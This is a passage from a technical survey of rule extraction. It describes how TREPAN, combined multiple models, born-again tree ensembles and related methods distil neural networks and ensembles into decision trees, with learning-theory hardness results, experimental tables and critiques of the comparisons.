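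Koch and colleagues showed how much the assumption about inputs matters. For arbitrary distributions, finding a tree of size $s$ is NP-hard even with queries, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Their proof starts from a map of junctions and roads, where guards must be posted at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a guard on at least one end. They define a function that takes a list of junctions and outputs yes only if the list contains exactly two junctions and a road joins them. An amplified version of this function has a small tree only if a few guards are enough. Anyone with the map can answer a query, so the answers do not reveal where the guards should stand.

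The learner's difficulty in this proof is computation, not missing information. The problem stays hard even when the learner has a full description of the function, and even when that description is itself a decision tree. Inspecting the network's internals therefore doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case, although Boix-Adserà (2024) proves in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that extraction can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch. Accepting a somewhat larger tree doesn't help either, because *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness to trees within any constant factor of the smallest. These worst-case hardness results concern specially constructed functions and don't show that typical networks are hard to describe.

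### What Craven could prove about TREPAN

In his thesis, Craven examined whether any such theorem covers TREPAN. Adding one test to the tree takes a manageable amount of computation, which grows as $m^2n^3v^2$ for a sample of $m$ cases with $n$ features, each with at most $v$ values. He found it harder to say how much computation a given level of fidelity requires.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is efficient only for trees of low rank, and nobody knows in advance how complex a tree a network will need. Rank measures how bushy a tree is. Bshouty's result suits rule extraction better because a network can answer membership queries. But its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, and that tree may be huge even when a small one comes close. Both results also require discrete features, such as yes-or-no ones, but several of the heart measurements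 are continuous.

Craven adds that PAC guarantees hold only if the training inputs come from the true distribution, which TREPAN only estimates. Real cases without diagnoses would meet this condition, since the network can label them. He says Bshouty's result implies that membership queries alone are enough for PAC learning, but he relies on a theorem of Angluin's that replaces equivalence queries with random examples. Bshouty's method therefore also needs inputs from the true distribution.

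Kearns and Mansour proved a result that comes closer to what TREPAN does. Slightly modified versions of C4.5 and similar learners reach any desired accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test does slightly better than guessing. The result covers continuous features but does not establish that the learning is efficient. Parity violates the condition when each test uses a single feature.

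Craven thought that agnostic learning matched the task best. In this setting, the learner doesn't have to assume that a small tree computes the network's function. It only has to find a tree nearly as good as the best of its kind. The T2 algorithm does this for trees with two levels of tests, but it was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 problems, and the computation needed for deeper versions grows exponentially with depth. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), membership queries can speed up agnostic learning for a known distribution but not for arbitrary ones, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Craven left open which assumptions would make it possible to prove that TREPAN learns efficiently.

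### Agreement with the oracle

In all these theorems the oracle's answers are correct by definition, because the function that the oracle computes is the one to learn. In rule extraction that function is the network's. What learning theory calls accuracy is then fidelity, and a PAC guarantee takes the form

$$P(f_S \neq f_T) \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The network's own mistakes do not appear in it, and a tree that meets the guarantee can reproduce every one of them.

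In the switch example, an extracted rule can agree completely with the network and still be useless. Suppose the network has learned the parity of the wrong three switches. The 31 queries will identify those three, and repeating the queries from other starting settings will confirm the result every time, so the network's error can be found only by checking the bulb.

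## TREPAN: trees from networks compared with trees from data

Testing whether a tree extracted from a network is also right about patients requires scoring it against the true diagnoses and comparing it with a tree learned directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik did this on four data sets in their 1996 paper on TREPAN, and Craven did it on six in his thesis the same year. The thesis uses a slightly different version of the algorithm and different settings, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

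### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN replaces the recorded labels with the network's predictions, then supplements the real cases with synthetic ones. It starts with a single leaf that gives every case the most common prediction. To grow the tree, it picks a leaf, turns it into a test and adds a new leaf for each outcome. Each new leaf stores the real cases that reach it and the outcomes of all the tests above it, which are constraints that any synthetic case for that leaf must satisfy.

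C4.5 can expand its leaves in any order, because it goes on until its cases run out and the result is the same. TREPAN never runs out of cases, and a tree that matched the network exactly might be too large to read. It therefore has to choose where to spend a limited number of tests, and it always expands the leaf $N$ with the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N)\,\bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(N)\bigr)$$

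Here $\text{reach}(N)$ is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and $\text{fidelity}(N)$ is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. TREPAN would expand it before a leaf that receives 5% of cases and agrees on half of them, which scores 0.025.

### How it makes up cases

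The synthetic inputs imitate the training data one feature at a time. For a feature with a few possible values, such as sex, TREPAN copies the frequencies in the data. For a continuous feature such as cholesterol, it places a small bell curve on each of the $m$ recorded values $\mu_j$ and averages the curves:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

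In the thesis, the width $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the estimate is smoother with fewer cases. TREPAN makes a patient by drawing each feature's value separately, within the range the constraints allow.

Some constraints can be met in several ways, such as "at least one of these two signs is present". In these cases, TREPAN picks one of the signs at random, favouring the more common one, makes it present and draws the other as usual. This introduces a small bias. If two independent signs each occur in half of all patients, a third of the patients with at least one sign have both, but TREPAN gives both signs to half of them.

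A more serious drawback of drawing each feature separately is that it ignores how real features depend on one another. Craven calls this a significant limitation and offers a partial remedy. TREPAN can re-estimate the distributions at each new leaf from the real cases that reach it, so a branch for men would use men's cholesterol values. Because a new estimate from only a few cases may be worse than the old one, TREPAN adopts it only if a statistical test finds that at least one feature's distribution has changed. Otherwise, it keeps the estimate from higher up the tree.

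### Tests that count signs

C4.5 tests one feature at a time, whereas a TREPAN test can check whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold. For example, a test might require at least two of $a$, not-$b$ and $c$. This idea comes from an earlier tree learner, ID2-of-3. TREPAN starts from the best single-feature test and adds conditions one by one, each time keeping the threshold $m$ the same or raising it by one. The thesis version accepts an addition only if it changes the split significantly. TREPAN never uses the same feature in two of these tests on one path, because finding a case that satisfies several overlapping tests can be computationally hard.

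One of the heart-disease trees in the thesis begins with a checklist of ten conditions, including female sex, no angina during exercise, a normal resting electrocardiogram and no major blood vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique. Patients who meet at least four are classified as healthy, and the rest go through up to six single-feature tests. The checklist adds up weak signs much as a network does, whereas a tree that tested one feature at a time would need many branches to do the same.

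Oddly, the checklist counts fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl towards being healthy. The tree alone doesn't show whether this comes from a quirk of the records, an error in the network or TREPAN's own search. But a doctor reading the tree can notice the item and object to it, which would be much harder to do from the network's weights.

### When it stops

TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. If every label so far agrees, the number of cases it needs is

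$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions it tolerates and $z$ is the cut-off on the normal distribution for the chosen confidence level. With the paper's settings, a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, $z$ is about 1.645 and 52 unanimous labels are enough.

TREPAN also caps the number of tests in the tree, at 15 in the paper and 31 in the thesis. In the thesis, it sets aside a tenth of the training cases, grows a series of increasingly large trees, and returns the one that agrees with the network most often on those cases. It never uses the true labels, so any accuracy the tree has on real patients comes through the network's answers.

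### Results on four data sets

Besides the heart records, Craven and Shavlik used the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, where the task is to predict each member's party. They also used two collections of DNA sequences. One has 468 sequences, some of which are promoters, the regions where the copying of a gene begins. The other has 20,000 sequences, and the task is to recognise those that code for proteins. The networks had at most one hidden layer. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned directly from the recorded labels. The results, in percentages of held-out cases, were:

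| Data set | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every data set, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoter data. They were also fairly compact. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's, although TREPAN's tests were more complicated and contained 36 conditions in total.

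TREPAN might beat C4.5 because its tests can express more. ID2-of-3 is a closer comparison, since it uses the same kind of test as TREPAN but learns from the recorded labels. On the heart data, ID2-of-3 was 3.6 points more accurate than C4.5, and TREPAN was another 7.2 points more accurate, a gap that the kind of test does not explain. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN led ID2-of-3 by only half a point.

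On the heart data, the extracted tree misclassified about 13 patients the network had classified correctly (4.3%) and corrected about 5 of the network's mistakes (1.6%). Because all the data sets have two classes, these shares add up to the rate of disagreement (5.9%) and differ by the gap in accuracy (2.7 points), so they can also be calculated for the other data sets from the published fidelity and accuracy figures. The tree was right in only about 27% of its disagreements with the network on the heart data, about a third on the protein-coding and voting data, and 40% on the promoters. On every data set, the tree lost more correct answers than it gained by departing from the network, so its advantage over C4.5 came from copying the network.

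### Results on six data sets

The thesis adds two tasks with more than two classes. In NETtalk, a pronunciation task, the learner is given a letter and its neighbours in an English word and has to predict which of five stress values applies. The telephone task is to diagnose faults in local telephone lines, choosing among three diagnoses. For choosing a test, Craven raised the minimum number of cases from 1,000 to 10,000. He also compared TREPAN with an improved version of ID2-of-3, which he called ID2-of-3+.

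| Data set | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 96.0 |
| Promoters | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Protein coding | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Voting | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| NETtalk | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 91.0 |
| Telephone | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 89.3 |

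TREPAN was more accurate than both direct learners on five of the six data sets. Its lead over both was significant at the 0.05 level on the heart disease, protein coding and telephone data. Across the five data sets where TREPAN led, the extracted trees kept between about a third (voting) and five sixths (heart disease) of the network's accuracy advantage over the better directly learned tree.

The exception is NETtalk, where ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributes this to the limit of 31 tests per extracted tree. The extracted trees averaged about 26 tests, against 137 for ID2-of-3+, and their fidelity was still rising as they approached the limit. If he is right, the network's knowledge of stress patterns could be extracted, but not into a tree that small. A reader who wants a short tree may therefore have to give up the accuracy that was the reason for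 using the network.

The telephone result has a different complication, because the networks had information that the direct learners lacked. The oracle was a group of 20 networks that voted, and the method that built them started from the rules of an existing expert system for diagnosing telephone faults. C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ had only the labelled cases. The extracted trees' 2.6-point lead over C4.5 could therefore have come from the experts' rules, the networks' way of generalising or the voting, and the comparison doesn't separate these.

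Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. C4.5 scored 71.0% on the heart data in the paper and 74.6% in the thesis, a difference of about 11 patients, although both tests used the same 303. Craven also warns that his tests may somewhat overstate significance, because results from different rounds of cross-validation are correlated. Even so, TREPAN leads the better direct learner on the heart data by about seven points in both works, by far the clearest result in either table.

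### Predicting an exchange rate

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had built to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. They had no plans to extract rules from it. The data ran from January 1985 to January 1994, with 69 features for each day, and the last 216 days were the test set. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but Craven scored only whether it got the direction right.

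This network may have helped the tree only by choosing features. A pruning step during training had removed all but 20 of the 69 features, and a tree extracted from the network would benefit from that choice even if the network had learned nothing else useful. Craven therefore ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ twice each, once with all the features and once with only the network's 20.

| Method | Accuracy over 216 days (%) |
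|---|---|
| Predicting the same direction as the day before | 52.8 |
| C4.5, all features | 52.8 |
| C4.5, the network's 20 features | 54.6 |
| ID2-of-3+, all features | 59.3 |
| ID2-of-3+, the network's 20 features | 57.4 |
| TREPAN | 60.6 |
| Network | 61.6 |

The smaller set of features helped C4.5 by less than two points and made ID2-of-3+ slightly worse, so feature selection doesn't seem to explain TREPAN's result. But the result is weak. TREPAN beat ID2-of-3+ by about three days out of 216. None of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level, and even TREPAN's eight-point lead over C4.5 had a $p$-value of 0.09.

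The control also doesn't rule out that some of the network's advantage may come from richer labels, which a direct learner could also have used. Weigend's network learned from the size of each day's change and from two quantities describing when the rate would next reverse and how far it would move by then. C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ learned only from "up" or "down", labels that don't distinguish small moves in the mark from large ones.

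The extracted tree had only 5 tests, while the other trees had 53 to 103, and it agreed with the network on only about 80% of days. Yet trading on its predictions would have earned almost as much profit as trading on the network's, and about ten percentage points more than trading on the best tree learned directly from the data. Craven's explanation is that the tree matched the network's large predictions but often missed the many that were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down".

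A network for controlling lifts in a simulated ten-storey building showed the same pattern more clearly. It had learned by trial and error, over 60,000 simulated hours, whether a lift should stop or carry on. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions almost equally. Nobody had recorded the right decisions, so no tree could be learned directly from data for comparison, and the experiment measured only fidelity.

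### Taking TREPAN apart

Unlike ID2-of-3, TREPAN learns from the network's labels, adds synthetic inputs, and has its own method for growing a tree and deciding when to stop. To find out which components mattered, Craven ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system and leave the rest alone. He let each version's tree grow to 31 tests on each of the six data sets and measured its fidelity on held-out cases as it grew.

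Some of TREPAN's components made little difference to fidelity. Trees that grew one whole level at a time were about as faithful as trees that always expanded the most promising leaf. Re-estimating the feature distributions at each leaf, which was meant to account for dependent features, gave almost the same results as estimating them once at the root. Tests that count how many of a set of conditions hold (m-of-n tests) helped more. On most data sets they gave higher fidelity for the same number of tests, and on the promoter data set a single m-of-n test matched the network better than a much larger tree of single-feature tests.

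The most important ablation for the present question removed the synthetic inputs. This version still used the network's labels, but only for the real training cases. The effect depended on the data set:

- On the heart, promoter and NETtalk data, fidelity was clearly lower without synthetic inputs.
- On the protein-coding and voting data, it hardly changed.
- On the telephone data, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

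The heart and promoter results support Craven's argument that trees suffer when few cases are left for choosing the lower tests. Without synthetic inputs, these trees often became less faithful as they grew, and they ran out of cases before reaching 31 tests. The protein-coding data also fit the argument. TREPAN requires 10,000 cases for a test and had 15,000 training cases, so it needed no synthetic inputs at the root and relatively few just below it. The voting data fit less well. With only about 390 training cases, some 96% of the inputs at the root were synthetic, but leaving out the synthetic inputs did almost no harm, so a shortage of real cases is evidently not enough to make synthetic ones useful.

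### Synthetic inputs unlike any real case

The telephone result surprised Craven, who traced it to how TREPAN generates cases. TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, although many features of the telephone data are known to depend on one another.

Suppose, for example, that a telephone line has ten yes-or-no readings that form five pairs, and that the two readings in a pair always match. If each reading is "yes" half the time, independent draws will make all five pairs match only once in $2^5 = 32$ attempts, so about 97% of the synthetic inputs describe lines that cannot exist. The network still labels these inputs, but no training case provides the right answer for them. TREPAN can't tell these labels from the others, so it uses some of its tests to describe how the network behaves in situations that never occur.

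The held-out telephone cases all come from real lines, so those tests do not improve measured fidelity, and they may displace useful ones. At the root, about three quarters of the inputs for the telephone trees were synthetic, enough to outweigh the real cases.

Another ablation made the synthetic inputs even less realistic by giving every possible value of a feature the same chance, whatever its frequency in the training data. Fidelity fell considerably on the heart, NETtalk and telephone data, most of all on the telephone data. Queries are easy to make, but their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the cases on which the tree will be used.

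Craven suggests two ways to make TREPAN's inputs more realistic. If many unlabeled real cases are available, as with DNA sequences, the network can label those. Otherwise, TREPAN could draw its inputs from a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents which features depend on which. He tested neither in the thesis. Both would need more information about how real cases are distributed, which the classifying network does not supply.

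### Fidelity is not accuracy

The ablations measured only fidelity, so they don't show whether synthetic inputs made the extracted trees more accurate. The claim that a network can improve on direct learning depends on accuracy.

On the telephone data, the networks were 65.3% accurate. A tree that disagrees with them on 5% of cases could be right on all of those cases or wrong on all of them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 70.3%. TREPAN with synthetic inputs reached 63.3%, and C4.5, which learned directly from the data, reached 60.7%. Leaving out the synthetic inputs might therefore have raised the tree's accuracy by several points or lowered it to slightly below C4.5's.

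On the protein-coding data, the extracted trees were significantly more accurate than those of ID2-of-3+, by 1.2 points, although synthetic inputs made little difference to fidelity. The advantage may therefore have come mainly from replacing the recorded labels with the network's, which could smooth out errors and exceptional cases. The extracted trees were also much smaller, so the way TREPAN limits tree size could also explain the advantage. Training ID2-of-3+ on the real cases, with only the labels changed to the network's, would have helped to decide between these explanations, but neither work reports such an experiment.

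### How the data sets were chosen

Craven says he selected the six classification tasks because networks did better on them than tree learners. This suits his purpose, since there is no need to extract a tree from a network if a directly learned tree is just as accurate. His tables show that when a network has an advantage, a readable tree can often keep part of it. Because of how he chose the tasks, they cannot show how often extraction would help on a new problem.

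This choice of data sets may also exaggerate the networks' advantage. Any measured lead is partly luck, and picking data sets by the size of the lead tends to favor those where the networks were lucky. If Craven judged the tasks by the same held-out cases that he used for his tables, the networks' true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the tables show. The same luck would also raise the measured accuracy of an extracted tree that copies the network.

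Both works also removed one feature from the voting data, the vote on freezing physicians' fees, to make the task harder. That vote is highly informative on its own, and greedy tree learners find such features most easily, so removing it probably hurt the direct learners more than the networks.

C4.5 and ID2-of-3 are only two ways of learning a readable model from data. In a later chapter of the same thesis, Craven tests another, which he and Jeffrey Jackson designed to learn a simple weighted checklist directly from the recorded labels. The checklists were about as accurate as the networks.

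## Ensembles as oracles: born-again trees and combined multiple models

When a tree extracted from a network beats C4.5, the reason may be what a network can express, how it searches, or, as on the telephone data, outside knowledge that went into it. Using an ensemble, a group of models that vote, as the oracle leaves fewer possible explanations. Its members can all come from one tree learner and one set of patients, and the student that learns from the ensemble can be another tree from the same learner. If that student does better than a tree learned directly, neither extra data nor a different learning algorithm can explain the improvement.

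### Bagging and variance

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced the standard way to build such an ensemble. Bagging is short for "bootstrap aggregating". To bag a tree learner on 273 patients, one draws 273 records at random, putting each back before drawing the next. Some patients come up several times and others not at all, so a typical sample contains about 63% of the patients, or 173 people. The learner grows one tree from each sample. Fifty samples give fifty trees, and the ensemble predicts the class that most of the trees predict.

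Voting helps because each tree depends partly on accidents of its sample. The argument is simplest for numerical predictions. Let $\phi(x,L)$ be the prediction for case $x$ by a model learned from training set $L$, and let $\phi_A(x)$ be the average prediction over all the training sets that chance might have supplied. If the true value is $y$, the expected squared error of a single model splits into two parts:

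$$E_L\left[(y-\phi(x,L))^2\right] = (y-\phi_A(x))^2 + E_L\left[(\phi(x,L)-\phi_A(x))^2\right]$$

The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The average model's error has only the first term, so averaging removes the variance and leaves the rest of the error unchanged.

For voting on classes to help reliably, the learner must also choose the most probable class more often than any other. Suppose that 90% of patients with certain features are ill, and that the tree learner calls them ill after 60% of possible training sets. A single tree is then right with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, while a large vote always gives the trees' most common answer, "ill", and is right 90% of the time, which is the best anyone can do. If the learner called them ill after only 40% of training sets, a single tree would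 be right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%.

There is only one training set, so bagging imitates the others by resampling it. This adds no information about the disease, and it can make a method slightly worse if small changes in the data barely affect it, in which case the method is called stable. Trees are unstable, and Breiman found that bagging reduced their error rates by 6% to 77% on 11 classification data sets. On simulated data with a lowest possible error of 14%, the error fell from 29.1% to 19.3%, which removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. On a diabetes data set it fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little avoidable error remained there, because the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had reached 22.3%.

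### Running the learner again on the ensemble's labels

An ensemble of fifty voting trees is about as hard to read as a neural network. Domingos (1998) proposed combined multiple models (CMM), which turns the ensemble back into one readable model. His base learner was C4.5RULES, which grows a C4.5 tree and rewrites it as if-then rules. CMM first bags this learner. It then generates many new examples, labels them by the ensemble's vote, adds the original examples, and runs C4.5RULES again on the combined set.

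On 26 data sets, CMM kept on average 60% of bagging's accuracy gain over a single run of C4.5RULES. For example, if the single run had a 20% error rate and bagging had a 15% error rate, a rule set that kept 60% of the gain would have a 17% error rate. CMM's rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as the directly learned ones, and they were more stable.

*Why Does Bagging Work?*, a shorter paper by Domingos, reports that the extracted rules had a lower error than the single run on 18 of the 22 data sets where bagging helped. The paper's introduction gives the number of data sets where bagging helped as 19, not 22. The same learner therefore produced a better rule set on its second run on those 18 data sets, although every label it added came from its own earlier output.

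Domingos holds that a learner's output must be accurate, stable and comprehensible to qualify as knowledge. An ensemble is more accurate and stable than a single rule set, but it is not comprehensible. CMM is meant to recover what he calls the "frontiers implicit in the multiple model ensemble", meaning the boundaries where the vote changes from one class to another.

A vote among trees can produce a boundary that none of the trees has on its own. Suppose the risk of heart disease rises with both age and cholesterol, so that the line between ill and well runs diagonally across a chart of the two. A tree that tests one feature at a time can cut the chart only parallel to its axes. With few patients, each tree may make just one or two cuts, which approximate the diagonal with a single coarse step. Trees trained on other samples put the step elsewhere, and the vote can combine them into a staircase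 of smaller steps that follows the diagonal more closely. A rule set can also describe this staircase, but it needs more rules than it would for a single step.

### Why one run was not enough

Domingos wanted to know whether bagging works because it approximates Bayesian model averaging, the ideal procedure in which every possible model votes with a weight equal to its probability given the data. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, a model $h$ that classifies $s$ of $n$ training cases correctly has the weight

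$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\,(1-\varepsilon)^s\,\varepsilon^{\,n-s}$$

where $P(h)$ is its probability before anyone sees the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each additional correct case multiplies the weight by four, so a model that gets five more cases right than another has 1,024 times its weight.

Bagging gives every model an equal vote. Using the proper Bayesian weights instead gave worse results on a large majority of the 26 data sets, which is evidence against the idea that bagging works by approximating the Bayesian ideal. Equal votes could still be the Bayesian answer if the prior probabilities favoured models that fit their training data badly. In that case, models with more errors on their own draws should have made fewer errors on the patients left out of those draws, but they made more on all but four data sets.

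Domingos's other hypothesis was that bagging corrects an excessive preference for simple models. C4.5 favours small trees and rule sets on the assumption that they generalise better, but an ensemble of 25 of them is far more complex. To measure the ensemble's complexity, he needed a single model equivalent to its vote. Such a model can be built by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. But 25 trees with ten leaves each would produce $10^{25}$ leaves, most of them unnecessary, so he used the CMM procedure instead. The extracted rule set was more complex than the directly learned one on every data set, and when he varied the pruning and the number of generated examples, error tended to fall as complexity rose.

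Some of the added complexity could come from the number of examples rather than from the ensemble's boundary. Tree learners usually build larger models when they have more cases, because more cases support more tests, and the second run had many more cases than the first. Labelling the same number of generated examples with the original single rule set would have separated these two effects, but the paper reports no such control.

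Another paper from the same period, *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (Domingos, 1997), credits the success of multiple models mainly to reduced variance. Bayesian weights are so unequal that most models have almost no influence, and averaging over the few that do removes less variance. The two explanations are compatible. A learner with few cases has good reason to prefer simple models, because the finer details of a complex one would mostly reflect accidents of the sample. Once voting has averaged out many of those accidents, the remaining details are more trustworthy, and a preference for simplicity that suited a single run becomes too strong.

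### The smallest tree that computes a forest's function

Breiman had worked on the same problem with Nong Shang in 1996, under the name "born-again trees". They asked which tree best represents a given prediction function when inputs follow a given probability distribution, according to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023). *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) reports that Breiman and Shang used an ensemble to create a data set, then grew a tree from it that was nearly as accurate as the ensemble.

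Vidal and colleagues set a stricter task. Given an ensemble $\mathcal{T}$, they look for the smallest tree $T$ that gives the same answer on every possible input:

$$F_T(x) = F_{\mathcal{T}}(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Their ensembles are random forests, which are bagged trees where each test may use only a random subset of the features. The method needs the thresholds inside the trees as well as the forest's answers. Together, the thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere within a box. The smallest tree therefore only has to separate boxes with different answers.

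The algorithm works on rectangular blocks of boxes. If all the boxes in a block have the same answer, the block needs a tree of depth zero. Otherwise, for each possible cut into a left and a right part, the depth is one more than that of the deeper part, and the algorithm takes the best cut:

$$\Phi(\text{block}) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \left\{1 + \max\left(\Phi(\text{left}), \Phi(\text{right})\right)\right\}$$

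The algorithm stores each block's result to avoid solving the same block twice, and it uses bounds to skip cuts that can't improve the answer. Skipping is essential because eight features with nine thresholds each give 100 million boxes and about $8 \times 10^{13}$ blocks. The problem is NP-hard, and so is even checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere.

They tried the method on six data sets, with forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The next table gives the average number of leaves and the accuracy on held-out cases. The exact trees are the ones with minimum depth, and their accuracy always equals the forest's.

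| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Forest accuracy (%) | Pruned tree accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3 | 94.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
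| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 33 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the average from 567 leaves to 227, still over four times as many as in the forest. Most of these leaves cover regions without data. Pruning removed every test that had training cases on only one side, and the average fell to 33 leaves with almost no change in accuracy. Some of the empty regions are impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, but the forest still assigns them a class. Reproducing the forest exactly therefore made the tree much harder to read and practically no more accurate on real cases. Vidal and colleagues leave open whether the empty regions affect how forests generalise.

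The pruned trees also help to explain why direct learning falls short. The six data sets were ones where a ten-tree forest clearly outperformed CART, the other standard greedy tree learner of the 1990s. Yet a single tree with a few dozen leaves can be as accurate as the forest. CART therefore did worse because its greedy search through the training cases failed to find such a tree, not because it was limited to a single tree.

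### Whether the same tree comes out twice

A person who reads an extracted tree to understand its oracle needs to know whether a second extraction would give the same tree. Greedy learners can produce a very different tree from a slightly different sample, because if the first split changes, every split below it changes too. An oracle can remedy this by labeling as many inputs as are needed to choose each split reliably.

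Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, worked out how many that is. They score each candidate test by the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the classes remain after the test, and compare the best candidate with its rivals. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the observed gap between two scores, $n$ the number of synthetic inputs and $\sigma^2/n$ the variance of the gap. A fresh batch of inputs would have a chance error of its own, so the variance of the difference between the two batches is twice as large. The algorithm keeps generating inputs until

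$$|\hat\Delta| > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off for the accepted risk $\alpha$ of choosing differently next time. Halving the gap between two tests quadruples the number of inputs needed to tell them apart, and for two equally good tests no number is enough. Zhou and Hooker therefore set a cap.

Each synthetic input is a recorded case with its values altered slightly, which preserves most of the dependence between features. TREPAN loses that dependence because it draws each feature separately.

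They tested the method on 836 patients, 257 of whom had severe depression, who had answered 88 questions. They extracted 100 trees from one random forest, allowing up to a million synthetic inputs for each test. All 100 trees had the same first two layers of tests, and 92 had the same first four. A psychiatrist could use such a tree to screen a patient with at most four questions, and it would agree with the forest about 90% of the time.

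Raising the cap from 100,000 to a million made the trees more alike but hardly more faithful. Different trees can imitate a forest equally well, so high fidelity doesn't guarantee that a tree's particular tests reveal anything about the oracle. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that many published explanations of this kind may depend on which synthetic inputs the algorithm happened to generate.

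However, all 100 trees came from the same forest. Training on another 836 patients would produce a different forest and perhaps a different tree, and generating more synthetic inputs cannot show how much they would differ. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess this. As a partial safeguard, they test whether the forest's predictions within a leaf vary by more than chance variation in its training sample would explain. If they do not, splitting the leaf further would only describe noise.

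They checked the safeguard on 500 simulated data sets in which the outcome depended on a single threshold. It allowed the correct first split in all but three of them and never allowed any other split. On real data, including the depression records, the trees reached their depth limit while the forest still showed signal within the leaves. This result, based on a criterion that accounts for the original sample size, supports Domingos's view that an ensemble's boundary is more complex than a small tree can express.

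### What lower variance can give

Bagging can correct only errors on which its trees differ. On parity, for example, a vote among greedy trees is no more informative than the individual trees. An extracted tree therefore can't learn a pattern from the ensemble if the base learner systematically misses it.

Within that limit, the ensemble does add knowledge, in the sense that it generalises better from the same facts, because its vote separates the regularities that most resamples support from those that depend on a few patients. The student may become more consistent even when its average accuracy stays the same. In a simulation by Zhou and Hooker with 1,000 training cases and an almost tree-shaped law, extracted trees were about as accurate on average as CART's, but their accuracy varied less from one training set to the next, so someone with a single data set would have been less likely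 to get an unusually bad tree.

These results also weaken the inference from the TREPAN experiments that an extracted tree beats C4.5 because a network has a more suitable inductive bias, since C4.5 trees can also provide better labels for a second run of C4.5. Lower variance may not explain TREPAN's advantage either, because Breiman counts neural networks among the unstable methods. Extracting one tree from a network and another from bagged C4.5 trees, using the same algorithm and patients, would show how much the network contributes beyond what voting provides.

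## Model compression and distillation into smaller networks

In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a student on an ensemble's labels, much as Domingos had done with CMM. They wanted a small, fast model, whether or not people could read it. They called the method model compression and used neural networks as students. Ba and Caruana (2014) report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that these networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate. According to *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post that reimplements the method, the student also outperformed the same kind of model trained on the original data. This comparison holds the kind of model fixed and changes only what it learns from, unlike the comparison of TREPAN with C4.5.

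### How MUNGE makes up inputs

An ensemble can label any input, but the inputs must first be collected or generated. Where there were no unlabelled cases, Bucilă and colleagues generated synthetic ones with an algorithm called MUNGE. It works on a copy of the training cases with the labels removed and every continuous feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

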